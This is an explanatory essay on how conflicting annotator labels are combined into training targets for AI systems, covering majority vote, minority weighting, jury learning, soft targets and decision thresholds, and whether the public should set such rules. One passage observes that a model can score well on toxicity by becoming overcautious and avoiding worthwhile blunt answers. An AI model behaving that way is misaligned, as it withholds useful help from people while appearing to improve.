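# Public and participatory ways of setting label aggregation rules for AI

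## What a label aggregation rule decides

Many AI systems learn by imitating human judgement. To build software that detects abusive comments, for example, a developer collects thousands of comments, asks people to mark each one "toxic" or "not toxic", and trains a model to give the same answers. These people are called annotators, and each judgement they record about a comment is a label. Annotators often label the same comment differently, but training requires a definite target for the model to learn from. A label aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the conflicting labels into that target. It determines whose judgements count, how much weight they get, and whether the target keeps any information about the disagreement.

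Developers choose these rules today, mostly without announcing it. Some researchers now argue that the public should have a say, and several of them work in social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that combine many people's preferences or judgements into one result. Whether the public could do this well depends a lot on what it would be choosing. An example with one comment and ten annotators shows most of what the choice involves.

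### Where labels come from and why they conflict

The simplest way to get labels is to have one expert label everything. This works for small collections but builds that expert's biases into the data. Larger projects hire several experts, typically collect two or three labels per example, and then adjudicate to settle on a single "gold" label. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) explains that experts are too expensive for very large datasets, so developers turned to crowdsourcing, in which many people, usually not experts, label examples for small payments or as part of a game.

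Start-ups now pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found a shift from people writing labels to people checking labels that a model has proposed. Checkers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more work. When models do all the labelling, their labels only partly reproduce human patterns of disagreement, according to earlier studies summarised in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026). In both cases, some disagreement is lost before anyone applies an aggregation rule.

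Much disagreement remains, for different reasons. Uma and colleagues cite an analysis of OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text, that attributed a quarter of the disagreements to annotators' mistakes. Some disagreement comes from badly drawn categories. In LabelMe, a collection of photographs, annotators had to choose between "street", "inside city" and "tall building", although a city street can have tall buildings on it. When Uma and colleagues merged LabelMe's eight categories into three, the majority's answer matched the expert's in 95% of cases, far more often than before. Annotators also disagree because some examples are hard to make out, such as a tiny blurred photo that could be a cat or a deer, or have two reasonable readings.

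People who understand the example and the instructions can still disagree, because they differ about what counts as sexist or offensive. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people and young adults, both historically at risk of harassment, were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic, as were people who had suffered harassment.

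Annotators' beliefs about the purpose of the task also matter. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which annotators judged outfits, among other things. They were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned, presumably because reporting a violation could get somebody into trouble.

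Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call disagreement caused by carelessness "noise" and disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences "signal". The kind of disagreement affects who should settle it, but the aggregation rule must handle the labels in either case.

### One comment, ten annotators

Suppose ten annotators judge whether a comment is toxic. Eight belong to group A and two to group B, which could be the group the comment is about. Two annotators from group A and both from group B call it toxic.

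Under majority vote, the comment is labeled "not toxic", because six of the ten annotators chose that label and four chose "toxic". *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) notes that gold labels in language research typically come from majority voting. The training data then omits the four "toxic" labels, so the model is trained as if all ten annotators had found the comment harmless.

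Majority vote counts every annotator equally. Social choice theorists call this property anonymity, and it is one of their best-known axioms, or stated properties that an aggregation rule must satisfy. But the rule gives equal weight only to the annotators who took part, not to everyone the system will affect, so it is less neutral than it looks. Fleisig and colleagues point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were whiter and younger than the country as a whole, and that projects often don't limit how many labels one person can give. The eight-to-two split in the example might reflect only who was online at the time. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, doubt that anonymity is the right requirement, because an AI system may affect some people much more than others.

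A developer who shares that doubt can change the jury composition, the share of seats that each group holds when its judgements decide an example. Give B half the seats. A quarter of the A's call the comment toxic and all of the B's do, so the toxic share becomes

0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625

and the comment is now "toxic", although no annotator has changed their mind. On a jury of twelve, that is an average of one and a half votes from the six A seats and six from the B seats. Two B annotators can't fill six seats, of course. The developer has to recruit more of them, let the two stand for the rest, or have a model predict how other B's would vote.

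The other way to strengthen B is minority weighting: each B label counts for more than one. If it has weight *w*, the toxic share is

(2 + 2*w*) / (8 + 2*w*)

which passes one half when *w* exceeds 2. At *w* = 4 the share is 10/16, or 0.625 again. That is no coincidence, since two B labels worth four each exactly balance eight A labels worth one each. For this comment "half the seats" and "a weight of four" are the same rule in different words.

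The weight and the jury rule give different results when attendance changes. Suppose eight A annotators but only one B annotator label the next comment. A weight of four gives B a third of the total, while the jury rule still gives it half. A public body would want the jury rule if it wanted B to have a guaranteed share, and the weight if it wanted each B annotator to count for a fixed amount. Someone would have to explain this difference to the body's members before they voted.

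Both methods also magnify mistakes. If one of the two B's clicked the wrong button and the true count was one "toxic" and one "not toxic", the half-and-half jury gives 0.375 and the verdict flips. Under majority vote, correcting the same mistake lowers the "toxic" count from four to three and leaves the verdict unchanged. Giving a small group extra weight is therefore much safer with more annotators from that group, but Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting many more labels from minorities can burden them unduly, particularly if the finished system serves them no better.

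### Hard targets, soft targets and thresholds

Every rule so far produces a single label per example. When the model is given that label as the right answer, the label is called a hard target. A soft target is the distribution of labels, which for the example comment is 40% toxic, or 0.4. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft targets on the ground that hard ones force a model to express false confidence about examples on which people disagree.

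A website that uses soft targets still needs a decision threshold, the score above which the system acts. Suppose the model has learned its target perfectly and gives the comment 0.4. The site would remove the comment if the threshold were 0.3 but leave it up if the threshold were 0.5. An assembly that voted for soft targets to respect disagreement would have left the decision about this comment to whoever sets the threshold.

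A low threshold doesn't always have the same effect as minority weighting. Both a threshold of 0.3 and a half-and-half jury remove the first comment. But a threshold can't distinguish that comment from a second one that four of the A's and neither of the B's call toxic, because both have a soft target of 0.4.

| Rule | Toxic share, first comment (2 A's and 2 B's object) | Toxic share, second comment (4 A's and no B's object) |
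|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Each B label counts twice | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Half the seats for B | 0.625 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, no threshold can separate the two comments, because the ordinary soft target records how many people objected but not who they were. Lowering the threshold removes more comments regardless of who objected to them, so a developer who wants to protect B in particular has to build that into the weights or the jury before training.

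But a high threshold can make the other choices irrelevant. Perspective API, run by Google subsidiary Jigsaw, is the most widely used tool for scoring toxic comments. It gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a documentation page for the comment software Talk, explains how a site can use these scores, with a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores above the threshold, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version also scores above the threshold, the software holds it for a human moderator. If scores matched the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, the software would publish the first comment in the table immediately under all three rules, and B would need almost three quarters of the seats to stop it.

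Perspective's scores do not correspond to annotator agreement, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The paper rejects the explanation, quoted by one user in a GitHub discussion, that a score of 0.8 means eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. It also reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial dataset, half toxic and half not, which resembles no real comment section. If the paper is right, a citizen who asked for removal "when most people object" could not get it by setting Perspective's threshold at 0.5.

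### Two options that are really one

With the most common training method, a model has the same optimum whether it learns from the percentage of annotators who chose each label or from every annotator's label separately. To an assembly choosing between the two, the second may sound more respectful of individuals because it doesn't merge anyone's answer with anyone else's.

That method uses log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the label it should have predicted. If the model gives "toxic" a probability *q*, then a "toxic" label costs −log *q* and a "not toxic" label costs −log(1 − *q*). Training on the ten individual labels means minimising

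−4 log *q* − 6 log(1 − *q*)

and training on the soft target means minimising

−0.4 log *q* − 0.6 log(1 − *q*)

The first expression is ten times the second, so the same *q* minimises both. Setting the slope to zero gives 0.4/*q* = 0.6/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.4. With the majority's hard target, the loss is just −log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0, meaning complete certainty that the comment is fine.

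In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove a general version, in which the software draws one annotator's label at random for each example on every pass through the data. The expected loss is the same as with the soft target, and the random draws add only some noise. They tested this on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles with many human labels each, scoring models by their log loss against the full spread of human answers, where lower is better. Random individual labels gave 0.505 and soft targets 0.510, a difference well within chance, while majority vote gave 0.728. With only five labels per photo, random labels did somewhat better than soft targets, 0.560 against 0.586. An engineer might prefer random labels for that reason, but it's hard to see a question of values in the choice between the two.

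The equivalence has conditions that are easy to miss. If some comments have twenty labels and others five, pooling all the labels gives each comment in the first group four times the influence on training of one in the second, unless the developer corrects for it. The result also depends on the penalty. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and each label, counting "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0. The average penalty over the ten labels would be 0.4(1 − *q*) + 0.6*q*, or 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 0. The model would learn from every label but still end up with the majority's answer. A ballot option to "learn from everyone" would therefore leave much undecided unless it also specified the penalty.

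The choice between hard and soft targets still matters, because training a model toward 0 is very different from training it toward 0.4. In practice the effect can be uneven. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, found that soft targets changed where a model agreed with annotators more than how closely it agreed overall.

### Who sets the rules now

Bachmann and colleagues observe that a few decision-makers usually settle the important design choices in AI development. Perspective is a good example because so many people depended on it. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Yet Hartmann and colleagues found no documentation of who its annotators were or how they labelled the data.

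They also found a gap between the published definition of toxicity and the instructions to annotators. The definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people out of a discussion. The annotation scheme required only one of the two. Nobody outside the company voted on this looser standard, which probably changed more labels than many explicit choices of aggregation rule would.

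Sites set their own thresholds, and researchers often used a cut-off such as 0.7 without reporting it. When a user asked on GitHub which threshold to use, they got a fairly typical reply, that 0.7 is a good starting point, depending on how far one can tolerate wrongly flagged or missed comments. The advice is sensible, but it leaves a judgement about free speech and harassment to whoever configures the software.

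Perspective's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Some alternatives are guard models, which are language models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, that check text against a written policy. Hartmann and colleagues note that with these models, whoever writes the policy defines harm. They want whoever builds any successor to Perspective to define toxicity together with the communities it affects and to record where those communities disagree. Bachmann and colleagues go further and think that how much each group's preferences count should be decided democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

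Several kinds of public body could make such decisions. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, drawn by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In a collective constitution exercise, members of the public propose or vote on principles that a developer then trains an AI model to follow. A regulator is a public authority with legal power over companies. Regulators in the European Union and Britain already enforce online safety laws that rely on someone being able to measure harmful content.

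## How much the choice of rule changes a model

Asking the public to set a label aggregation rule takes time and money, which is hard to justify unless different rules produce noticeably different models. The choice of rule matters only where annotators disagree, because majority vote, soft targets and extra weights all lead to the same result when every annotator gives a comment the same label. Annotators disagreed on 31% of the test comments in *What Majority Labels Hide*, the study of sexism detection in Arabic, and far more often in some other collections.

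Jury composition can change more labels, because a developer can include people who never saw the comment and have a model predict how they would have labeled it. Such a jury could overturn even a label that all the original annotators agreed on.

### How jury learning works

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method. The developer specifies who should fill each of twelve seats, the usual number on an American jury. A seat can go to "a woman" or, more narrowly, to "a Black woman with liberal views". The jury then decides every comment, although its members never meet or read the comments.

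The people who fill the seats come from the dataset. Gordon and colleagues used the survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which annotators rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each comment had only five ratings, and most annotators had rated just 20 comments, so the system has to predict how nearly every annotator would rate nearly every comment.

The system starts by predicting the rating each annotator would give a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts whether a customer will like a film. A language model converts the comment into numbers that represent its content. A second network combines these numbers with what the system has learned about the annotator and the groups they belong to. The group information helps because 20 ratings are not much evidence about one person.

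Then the system draws annotators at random to fill the seats. If four seats are for Black women, it picks four Black women from the dataset. The jury's verdict is the average of its twelve predicted ratings. Another draw could produce a different verdict, so the system repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median, or middle value, of the 100 verdicts. If the median is at least 1, the rating for "slightly toxic", the comment counts as toxic. A developer can also see how many of the 100 juries disagreed with that result.

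The method makes it easy to see how much a decision depends on the seats. Suppose the system predicts an average rating of 0.7 from group A and 1.8 from group B. With ten seats for A and two for B, the jury's average is

(10 × 0.7 + 2 × 1.8) / 12 = 0.88

and the comment is "not toxic". A third seat for B raises the average to 0.975 and a fourth to 1.07, so moving two seats changes the decision. Gordon and colleagues wrote software that finds the smallest such change automatically. The seats can also depend on the topic. Women could get six of the twelve whenever a tweet contains "#metoo", for instance.

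These results depend on how accurately jury learning predicts each annotator's rating. On comments it had not seen before, its predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model, which gives one answer for everybody. The standard model did worst for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, and jury learning reduced that to 0.65.

A version given an annotator's groups but no information about the individual only reduced the overall error to 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual. This is a problem for anyone who thinks of a seat as "the view of Black women", because people in the same group differ a lot and the verdict can depend on which of them the system happens to draw.

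Studies disagree about how much annotators' demographic groups explain their labels. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes earlier work by Orlikowski and colleagues in which adding one attribute at a time, such as age, did not improve predictions. The newer paper found that combinations of attributes helped substantially. But in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of labels for sexist tweets, differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation. Demographics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8%, and neither the annotators' gender nor their age had a significant effect. On such a task, adjusting the balance of men and women among the annotators would probably change very little.

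### What sixteen moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues paid 18 moderators of Discord and Reddit communities $40 each to take a survey of 30 to 45 minutes on how they would fill jury seats. They call this a field evaluation, although the platform in the survey was fictional. Each moderator saw a sample of comments and filled twelve seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The analysis covers sixteen juries because two moderators used the option "Other" to mean "anyone".

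If the juries had matched the dataset's demographics, White annotators would have held 74% of the seats. The juries that moderators chose had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries matching the dataset would have had. A 31.5-fold increase is possible only if non-binary people would otherwise have held about 3% of the seats or fewer, so a few annotators must have stood in for many. The researchers dropped about 4% of the seats because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of traits. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to the groups that the sample comments attacked.

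On average, these juries changed 13.6% of decisions compared with a standard classifier, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between moderators. Decisions changed more often on divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose decisions changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

One decision in seven is a lot for a large platform, but the choice of seats may not explain all of those changes. The standard classifier was also a different, less accurate model. When Gordon and colleagues tested both models against real groups of ten annotators with their original composition, the standard classifier missed the group's average rating by 0.41 and the jury model by 0.27. Some decisions would therefore probably have flipped even with a jury that mirrored the dataset. A cleaner test would run the jury model once with the moderators'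 seats and once with the dataset's own proportions, and count the decisions that differ. Gordon and colleagues also describe the dataset as balanced, so it probably has a higher share of toxic and disputed comments than an ordinary forum, where fewer decisions would flip.

Eighteen practitioners chose the jury seats. Twelve were White and none was older than 34. Gordon and colleagues think developers are responsible for deciding openly whose judgements a model reflects, though they want developers to publish the jury's composition so that others can challenge it. They repeated the exercise with ordinary platform users, but each person designed a jury alone, so the survey can't show what a group would agree on. The sixteen moderators each produced a different classifier, while a platform usually needs only one.

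*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to language models. Each juror is a model that predicts which of two answers a particular annotator would prefer, and new jurors join the pool as society's values change. The tests used simulated annotators, so they can't show how real people's changing views would alter the results.

### Five ways to handle the same ratings

Jury learning changes who decides. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also tested the effect of keeping the same annotators and changing only how their ratings are treated.

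In one study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety filter, so many of its answers were offensive. Each person rated five of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs, so each pair received an average of 3.1 ratings. People said whether they agreed that the response was toxic, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They also rated four other qualities, such as helpfulness.

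Ali and colleagues then used the toxicity ratings to train versions of seven language models without safety filters, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization, a method that shows a model a better-rated and a worse-rated response and makes it more likely to produce the better one. They trained each model separately for each of five ways of handling disagreement. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the change in score from the original models, pooled across all seven.

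| Rule | What the model learned from | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | Every annotator's rating, separately | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rating | A single annotator's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only pairs on which all annotators agreed | −0.039 |

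Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and about six times as much as full consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains information that is lost under majority vote and consensus.

The result for full consensus is weak evidence about the effect of that rule. Annotators disagreed on about 85% of the pairs, so the rule left only about 260 of the 1,761 for training. A model trained on so few examples will usually change less under any rule. To isolate the effect of consensus, the researchers would have had to train on the same number of examples under every rule.

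The winning rule had about three times as many ratings to work with as majority vote, which could also have helped it. But the amount of data alone doesn't explain the gap. Averaging leaves one rating per pair, as majority vote does, yet it came within 0.013 of the best result, while majority vote fell 0.084 short.

A more likely explanation is that majority vote works badly with about three annotators and five possible answers. If one annotator chooses "disagree", one "neutral" and one "agree", no answer is the most common and the rule picks one at random. Two annotators who differ always tie. In these cases majority vote is the same as taking one person's rating, which would explain why the two rules scored so similarly. In the first example, averaging uses all three ratings and returns "neutral". Ties would be much rarer with ten annotators choosing between "toxic" and "not toxic", so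 there is no reason to expect the 53% gap there.

Ali and colleagues also measured the effects of other choices, which can be compared with the gap of 0.084 between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote. Converting the five-point scale to a binary one made the reduction in toxicity 0.044 smaller. Models that learned from women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models that learned from men's. When the researchers trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, switching to a different training algorithm worsened the result by 0.139. In these experiments, the aggregation rule mattered more than whether men or women gave the ratings, but less than the training algorithm, which few assemblies would think to discuss.

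### Less toxic by whose standard?

The comparison treats lower toxicity as better, which is odd in a study of people who disagree about what is toxic. Men's odds of giving a response a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower than women's. The final test also requires a choice about whose judgement to use, and the study used GPT-4o-mini's, based on a short definition that covers rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks. Two experts checked 50 responses, and on average their judgements matched the model's 85% of the time. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but the test still reflects only one judge's view.

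A model can also improve its toxicity score by being too cautious. If half of the annotators think blunt answers are fine and half think they are toxic, a model that never gives blunt answers will score very well. Some of the answers it avoids may be worth having, since annotators also gave toxic ratings to a fifth of the responses they found emotionally aware.

The experiment is informative even for someone who rejects lower toxicity as a goal, because the same people's ratings produced clearly different models depending on how the researchers combined them. A developer could defend either averaging or majority vote as neutral. But the experiment can't show which of the two represents the annotators better, because it didn't measure how close each model comes to the full range of their judgements.

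### Training towards the spread of human views

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) used a measure of this kind. Jo trained a small language model, Llama-3.2 1B, on Pew Research Center opinion questions, with the share of people who chose each answer as the soft target. One question asked how much priority the government should give to increasing education spending, and 53.8% of respondents called it a top priority while 3.9% said it should not be done.

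Jo scored the model by how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, for its percentages to match the public's. Training reduced this distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Some of this improvement did not require training. When Jo only adjusted how strongly the original model favoured its top answers, by the same amount for every question, the distance fell to 0.17.

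Open-ended questions were harder. Jo also used questions from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers from a survey of 100 people. Training improved the model's score on new questions from about 0.74 to 0.67, where 0 is a perfect match with the people surveyed and 1 means no overlap.

Training on one topic helped more with related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions, than with unrelated ones, and the model trained on *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability. A public body that approved soft targets for one subject could not assume that the model would reflect public opinion on others or keep its other abilities.

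Bachmann and colleagues note that soft targets have improved classifiers' predictions in several settings. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) gives a recent example, from the task of finding arguments that leave a step unstated. Annotators often disagree about whether a text contains such an argument, and majority vote then tends to record that it doesn't. A model trained on soft targets found 71% of these arguments, compared with 61% for one trained on majority-vote labels. The two models also had different training objectives, so the paper cautions that the gain may not come from the disagreement alone.

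*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with one another and has a model learn each group's labels. It reports that this predicted labels better than both majority vote and modelling every annotator separately. The approach might also help with disagreement within demographic groups, since seats on a jury could go to groups of people who judge alike, whatever their age or race. Those groups would be harder to explain to the public than demographic ones.

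### Where the choice makes little difference

In other studies, moving from hard to soft targets hardly changed the model's decisions. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each of 6,731 Arabic comments as sexist or not. The paper compares models trained on the majority's label, on soft targets, and on each annotator's labels separately. The three methods averaged between 0.751 and 0.755 on a standard accuracy score where 1 is perfect. None of the 16 comparisons with majority vote showed a clear difference.

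Soft targets brought the models closer to the annotators on disputed comments, but mostly took them further away on unanimous ones. One would expect this if the models had become less certain about everything without learning which comments people dispute. Given one disputed and one undisputed comment, the best model identified the disputed one 67% of the time, compared with 59% for a simple model based on word counts and 50% for guessing.

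The type of model affected the kinds of mistakes more than the choice between hard and soft targets did. GPT-5.6 Terra, a large language model that worked from the annotators' own definition of sexism, scored slightly higher than the best small model trained on the majority's labels (0.799 against 0.771). But it wrongly flagged as sexist 35 comments with religious advice on matters such as women's dress, which the small models got right. All three annotators had labelled 23 of these "not sexist". The small models more often missed sexism without open insults, such as the claim that a wife's duty is obedience. An assembly that cared about religious speech would have had more influence by choosing between these models than by choosing between the two kinds of target.

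The effect of the targets also depends on the test. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, hard targets gave the best score for identifying emotions, while soft targets matched the annotators' uncertainty better.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found a similar split in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Models trained on hard and soft targets both got 69.1% of posts right, with about 80% right where the annotators agreed and about 58% where they disagreed. A third model, which learned each annotator's labels and then averaged its predictions, got only 54.5% of the disputed posts right. The scoring puts this model at a slight disadvantage, because it counts the majority's label as correct even when the annotators split two to one. Averaging can also hide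 minority views that the model has learned. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest trying jury learning next, but HateXplain has no information about who its annotators were.

The models' confidence did change. On posts where annotators were divided between "hate speech" and "offensive", the hard-target model gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the soft-target model and 0.50 for the model that learned from each annotator. Hard and soft targets would have led to almost the same number of errors on a site that acts only on the most likely label. But if the site sends uncertain posts to human moderators, the choice of target affects which of those errors the moderators get a chance to correct.

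## Which choices belong to the public and which to experts

Different aggregation rules can produce noticeably different models, at least on disputed examples, but that doesn't settle who should choose the rule. Hardly anyone wants to vote on the grade of steel in a bridge, for example, even though it matters to everyone who drives over it.

The argument for public control therefore needs more than an effect on people. It goes roughly like this:

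- A label aggregation rule determines whose judgement prevails where people reasonably differ.
- People who are subject to a rule of that kind should have a say in it.
- A public process can decide the matter competently enough.

If all of this is true, a developer who sets the aggregation rule alone is making a decision that belongs partly to other people. Choosing a grade of steel is a decision for experts, because engineers can test which grade holds the load. Some labelling tasks should be left to experts for the same reason.

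### Mistakes and differences of values

An engineer might say that an aggregation rule exists to recover the right answer despite annotators' mistakes, not to decide whose judgement prevails.

For some tasks the engineer is right. Suppose three people each say whether a medical scan shows a tumour. One is a specialist who is right 90% of the time, and the others are trainees who are right 60% of the time. The specialist sees a tumour and both trainees see nothing. If half of the scans in the collection show tumours and the three make their mistakes independently, the odds that this scan shows one are

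(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

or four to one. Majority vote would record "no tumour" and would probably be wrong. The best rule gives the specialist more weight than both trainees together. The trainees can't call this unfair, because a biopsy can show who was right.

Bachmann and colleagues point to epistemic voting, a branch of social choice theory that assumes a true answer exists and looks for the voting rule most likely to find it. The best rule depends on how the voters go wrong, and citizens can contribute little to calculating it. If the two trainees always made the same mistakes, for example, their two votes would contain no more information than one, and the odds of a tumour would rise to six to one.

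The same approach can go badly wrong with an insulting comment. No test comparable to a biopsy can settle whether a comment is insulting, so a developer who wants to weight annotators by reliability has to estimate it in some other way, such as by how often each annotator agrees with the rest. If members of group B often object to comments that most of group A would let pass, this method will reduce group B's weight as if its members were careless. But they may have understood every comment and simply think that people shouldn't have to put up with some of them.

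*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about chatbots. Developers show annotators pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the responses to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score that later training tries to raise. Developers usually think of this as estimating how good the answers are. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators want different things, fitting the scores also combines their preferences and settles trade-offs between values without showing how.

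So the claim about whose judgement prevails holds where annotators differ about values, and mostly fails where they are making mistakes about a checkable fact. Even on factual tasks, though, developers can't safely discard disagreement, as Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. Medical experts who label clinical data can disagree for good reasons. In another of their examples, a person checking an AI system's output notices a privacy risk that everyone else misses, because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with the output. A majority vote would discard her judgement.

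Fazelpour and Fleisher think disagreement is most worth keeping when a task is complex or uncertain, or requires knowledge that comes from particular experience. Keeping it matters less for routine tasks, and they don't think every minority view should be kept. They recommend asking annotators for their reasons and letting them respond to one another, which would help a developer distinguish insights from mistakes. Even without reasons, a record of the disagreement gives users reason to be less confident in the system.

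This is a good argument against majority vote, but it doesn't support public control. The woman who spotted the privacy risk is either right or wrong about it, and the sensible response is to let her explain her concern to the other evaluators. The argument for public control depends on the political importance of disagreement, which Fazelpour and Fleisher deliberately leave to others while they concentrate on what disagreement contributes to knowledge.

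### Most tasks are mixed

Even for the scan, somebody has to decide how likely a tumour must be before the software alerts a doctor. That depends on how bad it is to miss a tumour and how bad it is to frighten a healthy patient, which no biopsy can determine.

Judging whether a comment is insulting involves more of both kinds of question. Whether a word works as a slur in a certain community is largely a matter of fact, and some people know much more about it than others. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, a school of feminist philosophy which holds that people who have worked with others to understand and resist a form of oppression often notice things that outsiders miss. A Black woman in the United States who has done this may recognise that "Strong Black Woman", which sounds like praise, can be a harmful stereotype. Belonging to the group doesn't automatically give someone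 this knowledge, and people outside the group can acquire it.

There are two different reasons to give group B half the seats on a jury. One is that some B's know more about the insults, in which case the seats should go to those people. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups to find them. The other is that B's have to live with the insults, in which case any B has as good a claim to a seat as any other. Jury learning draws at random from each group, which makes sense for fairness but is a poor way to find expertise.

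Facts cannot settle every disagreement between annotators. Two annotators can agree about what a comment means, who wrote it and whom it hurts, and still disagree about how much hurt people should tolerate for the sake of open debate.

Political neutrality has even less to do with facts. Suppose a developer asks annotators whether a chatbot's answer about rent control is neutral. They can check the figures, but not whether a neutral answer should give each side equal space, give more space to the side with better evidence, or avoid the subject. Fazelpour and Fleisher report a proposal that a system should balance competing views when they are equally justified, and present views in proportion when there is a justified consensus, so that it doesn't inflate the outliers. This is reasonable advice, but people who disagree about rent control also tend to disagree about which views are justified.

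Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, count a disagreement as a legitimate trade-off between values if no external benchmark makes one side plainly correct and an AI system could take either side and still be accurate, competent, honest and lawful. One of their examples is economic growth against conservation. By this test, the public could reasonably vote on how much space the rent control answer gives each side, but it shouldn't vote on the figures.

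The test is harder to apply to a whole dataset, because the same label often covers both kinds of disagreement. An annotator who marks a comment "not toxic" may have missed the slur or may have seen it and not minded. Asking annotators for their reasons would help separate these cases before anyone decides what to do about them.

### Why people should have a say

People who dislike how a newspaper's website moderates comments can go elsewhere or not comment at all. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a scale for how democratic AI decisions are, lists a broader version of this idea, the libertarian critique that people should make their own choices about how they use AI.

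This seems right for a writing assistant, because each user can have different settings without affecting anyone else. But when a site removes a comment, it removes it for everyone, so the comment's author and the person it attacks can't both have the rule they prefer. Switching sites doesn't help much if the other sites use the same software, as many did with Perspective.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) argues more generally against involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call for participation is poorly justified because it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy. He also thinks that participation duplicates existing governance, uses a lot of resources and so leads to injustices, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

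Duplication would be a decisive objection if legislatures or regulators already set aggregation rules, but in Perspective's case a company set them and published very little about how. Cost is a more serious objection, because thousands of datasets need an aggregation rule and holding a citizens' assembly for each would be impractical. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in public spaces, responds that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure and should do the same for AI in proportion to the risk. On that principle, a widely used moderation tool might justify an assembly, but one used only by a small hobby forum would not.

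Himmelreich's objections don't support leaving the aggregation rule to developers. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making more democratic instead of adding more direct participation. A regulator that set aggregation rules and answered properly to an elected parliament would give people the kind of say he favours. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks, but consider eight sceptical arguments to be misconceptions. At least for aggregation rules, much of the dispute seems to be about how direct the public's say should be.

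A developer could also run the public participation, but *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that participation run by private actors can't replace democratic politics and shouldn't try to. A company's panel might give good advice on jury seats, but the company would still decide whether to follow it.

Kazeev and Phan support transparent public frameworks, but they raise a different problem, which is that a legitimate process can produce bad norms. Majorities have often endorsed discrimination. Kazeev and Phan also cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They want developers to treat accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness as minimum standards that a vote cannot weaken.

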